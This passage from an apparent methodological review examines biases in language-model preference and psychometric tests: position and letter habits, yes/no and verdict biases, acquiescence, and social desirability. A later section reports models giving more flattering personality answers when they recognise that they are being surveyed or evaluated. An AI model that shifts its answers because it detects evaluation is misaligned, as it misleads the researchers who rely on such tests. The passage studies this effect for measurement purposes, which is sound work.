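Making one option better can show that the model attends to content, but it cannot distinguish a habit from indifference. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, ranging from least to most desirable. They compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives, ten times in each order. As an outcome improves, a model should choose it at least as often as before.

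Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences had a choice rate that never fell. A fixed letter habit or indifference could keep the averaged choice rate at 50% for several steps, but neither would make it fall, so something else must have changed the choices in the remaining sequences, perhaps the wording of each version. The criterion is strict, since one small dip fails the whole sequence, and most sequences did show a clear upward trend. Turning reasoning on raised the pass rate for all three GPT-5.4 models, from 25.3% to 58.2% in the smallest, but lowered it for GLM-4.5.

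Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offer some evidence for a habit that persists across pairs. They asked twelve models to choose between investments with different returns and risks, and found that moving an option changed the strength of a preference more than its direction. It changed the choice itself only when the model was nearly indifferent, as we would expect if the habit were always present but usually too weak to decide the answer. However, they modeled the effect of position as constant, so their analysis does not test whether the habit fades on pairs with a clear preference.

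They also describe a check in which options A and B are the same investment. It shows how a model answers when it has no reason to prefer either option. If the model answers B to identical options but A on its locked pairs, the locks are probably not its usual response to indifference.

The most direct test of indifference is to offer it as an explicit option. Khan and colleagues reported that GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair of countries, which fits the indifference account, but they did not check whether it had locked on those pairs. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", and chose one of these between 48.2% and 100% of the time when stating their preferences. "Depends" may mean that the question lacks detail, so it should not count as indifference.

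*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), a study of simulated users, uses a menu with separate answers for "indifferent" and "not enough information". It labels the answers with arbitrary numbers such as 3, 5, 6 and 8, and varies the numbers and positions so that neither always goes with the same answer. A tester could give a model a similar menu for both its locked pairs and its firm ones, to test whether the locks express indifference or a habit that hides weak preferences. If they express indifference, the model should choose "indifferent" for the locked pairs and rarely for the firm ones. If a habit was hiding weak preferences, the model should mostly choose the options it slightly prefers, once labels and positions are balanced.

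Until someone runs that test, the best explanation probably differs between models. GPT-4o changed its answer when the amount of money changed, so it was not ignoring the content. DeepSeek locked on all 18 dilemmas in one client, but it chose firmly on most of them with reasoning enabled, which is hard to describe as indifference. Supporters of the indifference account could reply that DeepSeek has preferences only when it reasons, but then the 50% score would apply only to the client where it locked.

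### Tests with more than two options

Full permutation uses every possible order of the options, which soon becomes impractical as options are added, since ten options have more than 3.6 million orders. Cyclic rotation, which PriDe uses on its sample, needs only as many orders as there are options. For four options, the orders are 1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123.

Rotation and full permutation both put every option in every position equally often, which cancels a fixed preference for a position from the average. But rotation doesn't balance the order within each pair of options. With four options, option 1 comes before option 2 in three of the four rotated orders. Suppose a model has ruled out options 3 and 4 and chooses whichever of the other two comes first. Under rotation it chooses option 1 75% of the time and seems to prefer it, while under full permutation it chooses option 1 50% of the time.

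A different set of four orders avoids this without extra test runs: 1243, 2314, 3421 and 4132. Every option still appears once in every place, each option comes before each other option in exactly two of the four orders, and no option comes directly after the same option more than once. Effects that depend on three or more options at once can remain, and only using all 24 orders balances all of them.

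Neither method reveals a lock, because a model that always answers C still gives each of four options 25%.

*DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) uses rotation in a test of cultural preferences. Each of its 304 everyday questions, such as what people have for breakfast, has four options from different cultures, and six models answered every question in four rotations. Across all the study's conditions, this took 12,160 runs per model, compared with the 72,960 that full permutation would have needed.

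In one condition, the prompt also listed a fact about each option. The researchers rotated the facts separately from the options, giving 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, so they could measure the effect of the facts' order alone. The models chose the option whose fact came first between 27.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 42.2% (GPT-5.4 Nano) of the time, compared with 25% by chance. GPT-5.4 Nano chose the same culture under all four fact orders in only 36.3% of cases. Letter choices still stayed close to even in most models, because the rotation moved the first fact from letter to letter. An even spread of letter choices therefore doesn't rule out a position bias elsewhere in the prompt.

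Rotation may also have made some models look less culturally biased than they are. The three models whose choices depended most on fact order (GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3n) also spread their choices most evenly over the cultures when the prompt contained no facts or location. If they were similarly sensitive to the order of the options, averaging over the rotations would have made their choices look more evenly spread. Six models are too few to establish this, but reporting how often each model changed its choice between rotations would help check it.

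Each item in *GYROval*, the values test by Didenko and colleagues, has two options, so full permutation and rotation are the same and would only double the number of runs. The main study instead kept one order and repeated each item 30 or 50 times at temperature 0, where models nearly always give the same answer. Repeats in a single order cannot reveal position bias. Didenko and colleagues had found no substantial order effects in a pilot, but the records do not include how many items or models it covered.

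A check of the wording could identify which answer counted towards the measured value in 141 items, and in 129 of these (91.5%) it was the second option. By the formula for lettered tests, a model that chooses the second option 55% of the time regardless of content would gain about 4 points with this answer key. The models' scores ranged from 55% to 84%, so a bias of that size could reorder models in the middle of the ranking but not swap the top and bottom.

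Didenko and colleagues plan to repeat part of the study in both orders. They recommend checking whether each position receives half of the choices across both orders, how often the choice changes after a swap, and how consistently a model picks one position. The share of choices that change is especially useful when a score is near 50%, because it distinguishes a model that always picks the same position, which changes its choice on every item, from one with firm but opposite preferences on different items, which changes on none.

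## Which part of a yes/no answer carries the bias?

If a model answers "no" both when asked whether it approves of paying a ransom and when asked whether it opposes paying it, its view of ransoms can hardly explain both answers. But reversing the question does not show whether the model favours the word "no", the last option in "Answer yes or no", or rejecting whatever the question proposes. Any of the three could explain the lean towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in moral dilemmas.

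To separate them, Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave ten models 20 moral dilemmas, most of them from Cheung and colleagues' materials. The subjects include sacrificing some people to save others, redistributing money and assisted dying. In each dilemma, one course of action follows from weighing good and bad consequences and the other from a moral rule. Huang varied how much reasoning the models did, giving 23 configurations (12 of Claude, nine of GPT and two of Gemini), and collected 1.35 million answers, each in a new conversation. Some models refused to discuss two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results use the other 18.

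### Flip pairs

Huang's basic question is whether the model approves of the cost-benefit course. Its partner replaces "approve" with "oppose" and leaves every other word alone. Let p₊ be the probability that the model supports the course when "yes" supports it, and p₋ the probability that it does so when "no" supports it. This flip pair gives two figures:

- stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1
- bias = p₊ − p₋

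If a model answers "yes" to "approve" 90% of the time and "no" to "oppose" 30% of the time, p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.3. Its stance is 0.2 and its bias is 0.6, so it mildly favours the course of action and leans strongly towards "yes". To a tester who asked only the "approve" question, the model would appear to firmly support the course.

Stance and bias both run from −1 to +1. A model that always says "yes" has a stance of 0 and a bias of 1, while one with a firm and consistent view has a stance of 1 or −1 and a bias of 0. For a yes/no question, the bias is the same as the β that Huang and Zhang used to study sycophancy.

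The formulas can also measure a preference for other features of an answer, such as the letter A. In that case, p₊ comes from the versions in which A stands for the cost-benefit course, and p₋ from those in which B does. A model that always answers A has a stance of 0 and a letter bias of 1.

### The word or the place

Huang also printed the instruction as "no or yes", which gives one yes/no bias for each order. Half their sum is the part that stays with the word, and half their difference is the part that moves with the place:

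- word = (bias with "yes" first + bias with "no" first) ÷ 2
- position = (bias with "yes" first − bias with "no" first) ÷ 2

The word part and the position part add up to the bias in the usual order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had the largest bias in that order of any configuration, at −0.91, and answered "yes" less than 5% of the time across the two questions. Its word part was −0.70 and its position part was −0.21, so its bias with "no" first was about −0.48. The model avoided "yes" in both orders, but more strongly when "no" came last.

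These figures are less precise than they look because about a fifth of Sonnet 4.5's replies were not a clean "yes" or "no", which left only 43% of the planned sets of matching answers complete.

### Letters in place of "yes" and "no"

The word part still mixes the effect of the word "yes" with the effect of giving an affirmative verdict. Huang therefore had the models answer with letters, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. Varying the verb, the letter that meant yes and the option printed first gave eight versions of each question. The percentages below are invented.

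| Question | Letter for yes | Printed first | Affirmative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve? | A | yes | 75% |
| Approve? | A | no | 65% |
| Approve? | B | yes | 85% |
| Approve? | B | no | 75% |
| Oppose? | A | yes | 55% |
| Oppose? | A | no | 45% |
| Oppose? | B | yes | 65% |
| Oppose? | B | no | 55% |

This model affirms 65% of the time and rejects 35%, so its verdict attachment is 0.65 − 0.35 = +0.30. It supports the course in 75% of answers to "approve" and 45% of answers to "oppose", so its stance is 0.75 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.20. It chooses the letter A 45% of the time, which gives a letter bias of −0.10. It chooses the option printed first 55% of the time, which gives a position bias of +0.10.

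### Models that pass the simple test

The table gives Huang's results for some of the configurations. A positive figure means a lean towards "yes", the first option or the affirmative verdict. The first three columns of figures come from the yes/no format and the last from the letter format.

| Model and reasoning setting | Simple flip | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
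| Claude Sonnet 4.5, off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, off | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5, off | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, off | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, off | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, off | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

A tester who used only the simple flip would rank Sonnet 4.5 as the most biased model and GPT-5.6-Luna as one of the least biased. When the models answered with letters, Sonnet 4.5 hardly favoured either verdict, but Luna gave the affirmative verdict 71% of the time. Luna's attachment was +0.42 (95% confidence interval +0.27 to +0.58).

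Shuffling the letters and the order of the options would not remove such a preference. If the preference carries over to other tests, it will raise scores on forward-keyed questions just as acquiescence does, and only balanced keys will cancel it.

The repetitions make each model's answer to a given dilemma very precise, but they cannot make up for having only 18 dilemmas, and some lettered results use fewer (11 for Sonnet 4.5). In a simulation of the study's data, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. After Huang corrected for the large number of comparisons and ignored effects of 0.05 or less, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one bias.

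*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also finds that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". To keep this from inflating scores, it measures accuracy separately on items whose correct answer is "yes" and items whose correct answer is "no", and counts only the lower result. A model that always says "yes" then scores 0 instead of about 50%. This method works only where answers are right or wrong, and it does not show which part of the "yes" caused the lean.

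### Are "approve" and "oppose" opposites?

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), an audit that pairs opposite versions of moral questions, recommends negation as a test because it sets an exact standard for a correct response. "Approve" and "oppose" don't set such a standard because they are not exact opposites. Someone with no opinion about a ransom can truthfully answer "no" when asked if they approve of it and when asked if they oppose it, which would look like a bias towards "no". Someone who is torn might answer "yes" to both, which would look like verdict attachment.

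Having no opinion does not explain the results for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. In the lettered versions, a model without an opinion would still have picked the letter that meant no, whichever verb the question used, but neither model leaned towards no. Huang also compared two configurations that were undecided on nearly every dilemma. Sonnet 4.5 had a word bias of −0.70, while GPT-5.4-mini had almost none.

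It is harder to rule out that Luna was torn. Huang repeated the experiment on three configurations, this time rewriting the whole question so that "yes" chose one course in one version and the other course in its partner. Like "Do you leave the call?" and "Do you stay on the call?", these questions leave little room for a truthful "yes" to both. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with the letters A and B, and to between +0.07 and +0.13 across three sets of labels, with all three intervals including zero. A word bias of −0.29 towards "no" appeared in the yes/no format. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 leaned further towards "no" than before.

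Luna's original figures were already hard to reconcile. "Yes" is an affirmative answer, so a model that prefers to affirm should say it too often, yet Luna said "yes" to about half of the "approve" and "oppose" questions. A bias towards the word "no" may have cancelled the preference for affirming. The repeat fits this explanation, because the gap between the two formats hardly changed, from 0.42 + 0.03 = 0.45 with the verbs to 0.13 + 0.29 = 0.42 with the rewritten questions. A steady bias of a little over 0.4 towards the word "no", combined with a preference for affirming that depends on the wording, would produce all four figures.

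Luna's word preference reversed when the labels were "I do" and "I do not", with a lean of 0.29 towards "I do". It had almost no preference between the Chinese words for yes and no. Neither pair includes the English word "yes", so these results do not rule out a bias against that word. The lettered prompts use the words "yes" and "no" to explain the letters, so they may not completely remove the influence of those words.

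Luna's verdict attachment therefore depends on the content of the question, which a response style should not. It appeared with all five sets of labels on which Huang ran the full design, and at all three reasoning settings, so it is not a preference for one symbol. But most of it disappeared when Huang rewrote the question, and the remainder may be zero. Sonnet 5's attachment depended on the labels. It was +0.26 with letters and +0.25 with numbers, but −0.10 with plus and minus signs. Huang did not test rewritten questions on Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.4-mini.

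### Ratings and free text

Huang also measured the models' views in two ways that didn't use a yes/no code. In the first, each model rated how acceptable each course was. The questions came in 24 forms, which varied the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), the end of the scale that meant acceptable, the wording and the course being rated. The graded stance, θ, is the average rating of the cost-benefit course minus that of the alternative, with both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A habit of giving high numbers raises both ratings, so it cancels out. Within a configuration, estimates of θ from different forms of the question typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21, which is small compared with a yes/no bias of 0.9.

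In the second, the models stated their decision in their own words, and two other models, one from the Claude family and one from the GPT family, independently judged which course each reply chose. Huang collected 23,035 replies from 21 configurations. Both judges found a clear choice in 97.5% of them. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and disagreed only about whether a reply had made a choice.

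That agreement shows that the replies were clear, but not that they were unbiased. The better evidence is that the free-text choices ranked the dilemmas much as the ratings did, with a median correlation of 0.87 across configurations. They correlated equally well with the stance from the balanced yes/no questions, so averaging over the reversed versions recovered much of the models' view even where single answers were unreliable. Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the lowest correlation with the balanced stance, at 0.70, as would be expected if the content of the dilemmas had little effect on its yes/no answers because of its bias. These correlations compare only the order of the dilemmas, so they could be high even if a method shifted every dilemma towards the same course of action.

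### When a small bias means little

A pull towards "no" cannot change an answer of which the model is certain, so its average bias depends on how many of the dilemmas it finds hard. Huang therefore fitted a curve with two parameters to each configuration:

p₊ = σ((θ + m) ÷ s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m) ÷ s)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. Susceptibility, m, is how far the wording or position shifts the model along the graded scale. Decisiveness, s, is the width of the range of views that produce mixed answers, so a model with a small s switches abruptly from one answer to the other.

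Suppose m and s are both 0.1. When the model is evenly divided on a dilemma (θ = 0), p₊ is σ(1) = 0.73 and p₋ is σ(−1) = 0.27, so the bias is 0.46. When θ is 0.6, p₊ is σ(7) and p₋ is σ(5), both above 0.99, so the bias is less than 0.01. The model is equally susceptible in both cases, but a test made up of easy dilemmas would show almost no bias.

Three configurations with a small average bias illustrate the difference.

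- GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still had a fitted word shift of only −0.03. This is good evidence of robustness, although the interval runs from −0.12 to +0.09.
- Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three. The fit attributes its small average to opposing pulls, towards the word "no" and towards the first option, which the other 15 dilemmas mostly hid.
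- Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning switched so abruptly between verdicts (s = 0.03) that the data barely constrain how a truly balanced dilemma would affect it.

Easy questions may also help explain why two studies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 found different amounts of bias. Huang and Zhang found that it leaned towards "no" by only 4.5 points on arithmetic, or −0.045 on this scale. On Huang's dilemmas, the same model without reasoning had a bias of −0.27, though the two studies differ in more than difficulty.

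Huang tested the fit by predicting Haiku 4.5's biases on ten new dilemmas before looking at its yes/no answers to them. The average word bias was predicted to be −0.44 and was observed to be −0.49. The average position bias was predicted to be −0.37 and was observed to be −0.32. But the predictions for single dilemmas correlated only weakly with the results (0.20 for word and 0.39 for position), and reusing the old average instead of the fit would have predicted the position bias better. The fit is more useful for explaining why a small average can mislead than for forecasting answers.

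### What reasoning changed

Large biases shrank when models reasoned at length before answering. The simple-flip bias went from −0.91 to −0.22 in Sonnet 4.5, from −0.74 to −0.42 in Haiku 4.5 and from −0.32 to −0.04 in Opus 5.

A model's average bias can fall without the model becoming less susceptible. On an evenly divided dilemma, the fitted bias depends only on m ÷ s. In Haiku, reasoning reduced both m and s, and the ratio for the word went from −1.11 to −1.21. The fit predicts a word bias of about −0.50 on such a dilemma without reasoning and −0.54 with it. Haiku's average fell because reasoning made it more certain, which left fewer dilemmas on which the word could change the answer. In Sonnet 4.5, the ratio itself shrank from −2.24 to −0.70, although Huang considers the fit without reasoning too uncertain to give more than a direction.

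Reasoning also affected some biases and not others. At maximum effort, Sonnet 4.6's position bias shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, while its word bias stayed near −0.15. In Luna, the simple flip hardly changed as the reasoning setting rose from none to low to high (−0.08, −0.07, −0.09), but verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 to +0.22. Part of that difference may be because Luna, at the high setting, answered 62% of the yes/no questions without reasoning, but only 21% of the lettered ones.

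Reasoning settings are generally a poor guide to how much a model reasons. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 answered without any reasoning more than 96% of the time. When Huang allowed Sonnet 4.6 up to 8,000 reasoning tokens, it typically used seven. A tester who compares settings should therefore report how many reasoning tokens the model used.

### Newer models and other languages

Huang's data collection ended in August 2026, so the study includes none of the strongest models of December 2026. Results for a model can also go out of date even if its name doesn't change. Between June and August, the effect of option order in Sonnet 4.6 roughly halved on a set of repeated questions, while the effect of reversing the verb stayed at −0.27.

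*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) is a later study that includes some newer models. It draws on 1.1 million replies from eight models, including GPT-6 luna and GPT-6.1 sol, to questions about up to 105 short moral stories in six languages. On plain yes/no questions, every model leaned towards "no" in every language. On average, 39% of answers were "yes", where a consistent model would give 50%, which is a bias of −0.22 on the scale used above.

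Huang and colleagues also used letters, but each letter stood for a full statement about the story instead of "yes" or "no". The models chose the statement listed second 55% of the time. They chose the statement containing the word used in the question 58% of the time, so they were more likely to judge an act "wrong" when asked whether it was "wrong" than when asked whether it was "right". Huang and colleagues describe this as an echo of the question's wording. It could equally be a mild form of verdict attachment, since repeating the question's word also affirms what the question proposes.

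The preference almost disappeared with negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" That question still contains "wrong", so the preference should have persisted if it were a simple echo of the word. This result counts against the echo explanation, but it doesn't establish verdict attachment, because a negative question makes it less clear which statement is the affirmative one.

The same ambiguity affects the word "yes". The models had to begin a sentence with "yes" or "no", and the researchers compared that word with what the rest of the sentence asserted. They counted "yes" to "Wasn't it wrong?" as a verdict of "wrong". The word and the sentence conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions, though some of those conflicts were errors by the model used to classify the sentences. On negative questions, they conflicted in 31.3% of replies. The judgements in the sentences closely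 matched those in free replies to the same stories, with a correlation of 0.94. The models' judgements had mostly stayed the same while the meaning of "yes" had changed, so a tester who scored only the first word would have mistaken this for a change of values.

### Looking inside the model

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, looked for the same separation in the internal activity of open-weight models. They asked models whether a proposed answer was correct, and built a simple readout that predicted from the final layer's activity whether the answer was correct. The readout's score is how often it ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.815 on the ordinary question and 0.650 when the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?"

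To find out whether the judgement had been lost, the researchers gave the models the same input under different instructions and subtracted one pattern of activity from the other. The differences followed a few recurring directions, typically eight. After the researchers removed these directions, the readout scored 0.802 on the negated question, which they had not used to find the directions. Changing only the answer symbols, such as from "yes" and "no" to "A" and "B", had little effect on the original readout. Making "no" mean correct had lowered its score to 0.640, and removing the directions brought the score back up to 0.781.

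In these models, much of the information about the judgement survived when the question or the meaning of the answers was reversed. Jang and colleagues could read it in the middle layers, while the disruption appeared mainly in later ones. This supports measuring the judgement and its expression separately. However, the models were older, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the tasks concerned correctness, logical inference and safety. A model may have no settled judgement on a moral dilemma, in which case the wording of the answer could help form the verdict as well as distort it.

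## Is what tests share a response style or something with content?

Tests of different traits often rank language models in similar orders. A response style could cause this, but so could a real difference in what the models will claim about themselves. Much of the evidence comes from *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, in which one component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in questionnaire scores.

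The researchers gave 50 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, 45 questionnaires on subjects including anxiety, inner speech, religion and sexism. They then looked for components, weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The second component accounted for only 12.0% of the variance.

### Scores that ignore the answer key

A tester would normally reverse the answers to reverse-keyed items and average them all. These researchers let the responses decide how each item counted. Within each questionnaire, they looked for items whose answers rose and fell together across models, and gave each item a weight according to how closely it followed that pattern. A model's score was

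w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …,

where w is an item's weight and z is how far the model's answer lies above or below the average answer of all models. The official key plays no part in this.

As a result, balanced keys no longer ensure that the bias cancels out of the scores. Suppose models answer T + b to forward-keyed items and −T + b to reverse-keyed ones, where T is the trait and b the bias. If the models differ mostly in T, answers to the two kinds of item move in opposite directions and the items get weights of opposite sign, so the score measures the trait. If the models differ mostly in b, all the answers move together and the items get weights of the same sign. On a balanced questionnaire, the trait then cancels out and the score measures only the bias. Two balanced tests of unrelated traits would not correlate under their official keys, but with these same-sign weights they would correlate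 perfectly, apart from noise. In practice, trait and bias are not separated this cleanly, partly because the method often found several dimensions in a questionnaire and used only one of them.

The sign of each score is arbitrary too, because the weights fit equally well if all of them change sign. A high score on an anxiety questionnaire may therefore mean more anxiety or less. This doesn't affect the 47.1%, but interpreting the component requires looking at how individual items correlate with it.

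If the component were a pure tendency to agree, models that score high on it should agree more with every item. Seven of the ten strongest negative correlations come from the BIS/BAS scales, which measure sensitivity to reward and punishment. In a published form, *BIS/BAS*, 1 means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me". If the researchers kept that order, these negative correlations would mean that high-scoring models agreed more with items such as "How I dress is important to me", as a tendency to agree predicts. A readiness to claim human experiences could also produce this result, but a preference for high numbers could not, because agreeing meant giving a low number.

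A general tendency to agree explains another of the ten items less well. High-scoring models tended to agree less that they usually remain calm when things go badly (r = −0.65). Unless the response scale for that item also ran from true to false, the component must partly reflect the content of the items.

### The evidence for content

The researchers interpret the component partly as a willingness to claim inner experience and partly as social desirability. To support the first part, they asked the models to answer as a typical human would, and the variance between models on a typical item fell by about 61%. When they instead asked each model about its own functional counterpart to the human state in question, the variance rose by about 20%.

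A model with a fixed tendency to agree should show it in any role, so the fall in disagreement under the human prompt is evidence that a fixed tendency isn't the whole explanation. But habits may matter most when a question has no obvious answer, as Messick argued about people. Models can roughly predict how a typical human would answer "I often feel lonely", but they have less to base an answer on when responding as themselves. The human prompt could therefore have reduced disagreement by giving the models something other than habit to rely on.

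The researchers also computed a second score that gave more weight to items on which disagreement fell most under the human prompt. This score had a correlation of 0.86 with the component. That is weaker support than it seems, because the second score is a weighted average of the models' answers without reverse scoring, so a model that agreed with everything would score high on it. Acquiescence would therefore also predict a high correlation.

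Human ratings of the items provide the third piece of evidence. Three psychology students rated items from 1 to 7 on six properties, without seeing the models' answers. Across the 289 items that had both ratings and a correlation with the component, the six properties together explained 22.1% of the variation in that correlation. With the other properties held constant, items about inner life correlated more positively with the component (standardised coefficient +0.23, 95% confidence interval +0.05 to +0.41), and items that would flatter the respondent correlated more negatively (−0.41, −0.65 to −0.16). The other four properties had no clear effect.

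These ratings show that content matters, because a uniform tendency to agree would not depend on whether an item was flattering. But they cannot show how much of the component is acquiescence, because that tendency would raise the correlations of all the items, and the analysis removed the average correlation before fitting the ratings. The 22.1% describes differences between items, so it isn't a share of the 47.1%.

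Neither the main analysis nor the appendices include a model of acquiescence. The study therefore cannot rule out that a tendency to agree accounts for much of the component, while inner-life content and social desirability affect which items show it most.

One of the 45 questionnaires could help test this. In *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, Arias, Ponce and colleagues (2020) replaced the word "intelligence" in questionnaire items with the invented word "gavagai". If models that score higher on the component agree more with such items, a willingness to describe inner experience is unlikely to be the reason. The test would be imperfect, because 81.3% of the people in the original study gave "gavagai" a meaning, and models may too.

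### A follow-up with an acquiescence index

Largely the same team later built a measure of acquiescence into a new questionnaire. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) argue that the original component combines two things. One is a willingness to admit to experiences developers might consider unsafe for an assistant, such as distress, loss of control or a desire for power. The other is a warm self-description that developers encourage, with items about happiness, meaning and absorption.

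Their questionnaire has 24 items per scale, of which only four are reverse-keyed. By the formula for one score, two thirds of a tendency to agree (1 − 2 × 4/24) remains in each scale. The questionnaire also contains two pairs of opposite statements, and agreeing with both in a pair counts as acquiescence.

Among 183 open-weight models, the two scales correlated at 0.36, but only at 0.03 after adjusting for the acquiescence index. The researchers report that raw scores correlate with acquiescence at about 0.6, both here and in the original set of items. If each scale correlates with the index at 0.6 and the scales share nothing else, they should correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which matches the observed value. The index is rough because it has only four items, but the result suggests that acquiescence was almost all the two scales shared.

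The scales still measured something besides acquiescence. In a separate set of 41 models, the quarter that scored lowest on the "unsafe" scale averaged 0.19 for agreement with distress items, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the same models played a typical person, their average rose to 0.47. The highest-scoring quarter hardly changed, from 0.54 to 0.58. If the low scorers had just tended to disagree, they should also have disagreed when playing a typical person.

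A comparison of 67 models before and after post-training supports the same conclusion. The score for the warm self-description rose by an average of 0.20, with increases in 62 models, while the "unsafe" score rose by only 0.04. Both scales have the same number of reverse-keyed items, so a stronger tendency to agree should have raised both by similar amounts. The researchers also had to change how the models answered, because base models cannot follow a chat format, but that change applied to both scales.

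The original component is therefore probably a mixture of acquiescence and the models' tendency to describe themselves in certain ways. Acquiescence can explain why scores on such different questionnaires rise together, and the tendency explains why some items show the pattern more than others.

### Why flattering answers pass the reversed-item test

Plisiecki and colleagues compare the suppression of "unsafe" answers to social desirability, except that the developer, rather than the respondent, manages the impression. Reversed items cannot detect this suppression, because it affects the answers in the same way as a trait would.

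Suppose a model shifts its answers towards the flattering end by d. On a test of agreeableness, this raises the average of the forward-keyed items by d and lowers the average of the reverse-keyed items by d. The trait estimate, which is half the difference between the two averages, rises from T to T + d. The bias estimate, which is half their sum, does not change. On a test of neuroticism, where a low score is flattering, the trait estimate falls to T − d.

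If models differ in d, balanced tests of unrelated traits will correlate. Suppose that each trait and d vary independently across models, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness would then each have a variance of 0.18, and their covariance would be 0.09, so they would correlate at 0.5 with each other and at −0.5 with neuroticism. The signs of such correlations help to distinguish acquiescence from social desirability, because those due to acquiescence depend on how the items are keyed, while those due to social desirability depend on which end of each trait is flattering.

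One way to test for social desirability bias is to vary how obvious it is that the model is being evaluated. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* by changing how many items of a 100-item personality inventory they put in each prompt. The table gives GPT-4's scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Trait | One question per prompt | Twenty questions per prompt |
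|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

Every score moved in the flattering direction, by an average of 0.82 points, or 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could recognize a personality survey from five of its questions more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey had about the same effect as showing it five questions at once.

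The ordinary inventory, which mixes forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, produced an average shift of 0.82 points. When Salecha and colleagues rewrote it so that every item was reverse-keyed, the shift fell to 0.37 points, or 0.54 human standard deviations. When every item was forward-keyed, it was 0.76 points, or 1.15 standard deviations. They conclude that acquiescence cannot be the whole explanation. Acquiescence may not even explain the difference between the two rewritten versions. If a growing tendency to agree had caused that difference, the shift on the ordinary inventory should have fallen between the other two, but it was larger than both. The reversed items contained negations, and GPT-4 may have handled those less well.

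The same model can have both habits. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) subtracted the average of the reverse-scored items from the average of the forward-keyed ones. The difference was near zero for people, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. This difference is twice the half-sum estimate of bias, so the models leaned towards agreement by 0.3 to 0.75 points.

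Meyer and colleagues put each item in a new conversation in their main experiment, which may help explain why they found trait estimates near the middle of the scale and little sign of social desirability. GPT-4's scores were also near the middle when it saw one question at a time. In the 45-questionnaire study, the model also saw only one item, but the neutral prompt began by telling it that it was completing a psychometric questionnaire, which could have encouraged flattering answers.

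Newer models can also change their answers to make a good impression. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people with known personality profiles, first answering honestly and then trying to make the best possible impression. On rating scales, scores on all five traits shifted significantly in the flattering direction in all nine models.

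They then arranged the same 60 statements in 30 pairs and asked the models which statement in each pair was more accurate. The two statements concerned different traits but were about equally flattering, much like the control Messick described. Only four of the 45 shifts remained significant. The pairs recovered the assigned personalities somewhat less well than the ratings did, though they also produced only half as many answers. The experiment shows that the models can fake a good impression when asked and that matched pairs make this harder, but not how much the models do it without being asked.

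### What a crossed design recovers

Kriegmair and Wulff avoided questions about the self by having models rate words. In a crossed design, every respondent rates every item, so it is possible to separate a model's general leaning from its views on particular items. They used 14 rating scales, including morality, humour and how strongly a word is associated with men or women, and collected 74.9 million ratings. For each scale, they fitted

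rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + noise.

The word term is the models' consensus on a word, and the model term is a model's general leaning. The model × word term is a model's idiosyncrasy, or how far it departs on a particular word from what the first two terms predict.

The invented ratings below show what a total would miss. Three models rate how closely two words relate to morality, from 1 to 7.

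| Model | "Mercy" | "Profit" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Q | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The overall average is 4, and the models together rate "mercy" two points above "profit". Model Q follows this consensus but rates everything two points higher. P and R have the same average, so their totals would be identical, but P rates "mercy" four points above "profit" and R rates them equally. Given the consensus and P's low average, P's expected rating for "mercy" is 4. Its actual rating is 5, so its idiosyncrasy for that word is +1, and R's is −1.

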